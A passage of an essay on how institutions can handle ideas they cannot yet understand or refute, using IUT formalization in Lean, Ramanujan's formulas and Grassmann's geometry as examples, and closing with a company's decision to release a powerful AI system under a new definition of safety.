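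Money and goodwill can also fail, as they did at Oxford. Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) now presents Lean as a way to communicate the proof as well as verify it, and offers skeletal code for the disputed step. Writing that step out in full would force both sides to state exactly which objects they treat as the same.

The last option is to accept an unexplained idea because it has consequences that people can check, as Hardy did with Ramanujan. Overseers need to be careful about what the check covers. Xena warns that people have to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that in many cases nobody has yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. A faithful translation into Lean requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this is in general harder than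 any problem a computer can solve. Their result rules out a program that could certify every translation, but it concerns all possible texts, and in practice a reader can often ask the author what a sentence means.

Requiring an idea to have testable consequences also favors unfamiliar ideas that can be tested quickly. Mathematicians could check Ramanujan's formulas to many decimal places on the day they arrived. Grassmann's book offered a better language for geometry, but that language took decades to prove useful. Most new frameworks in philosophy will also take a long time to prove useful.

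An institution can combine these rules by continuing to consider ideas it can't refute, trying them where mistakes do little harm, and focusing its efforts at explanation on those whose consequences have checked out. But only the first rule is available if a company wants to use a new definition of "safe" to decide whether to release a powerful system. That decision has no low-stakes version, and the consequences that people can check concern weaker systems. The company would therefore have to delay both adopting the definition and releasing the system while people work on explaining the definition.
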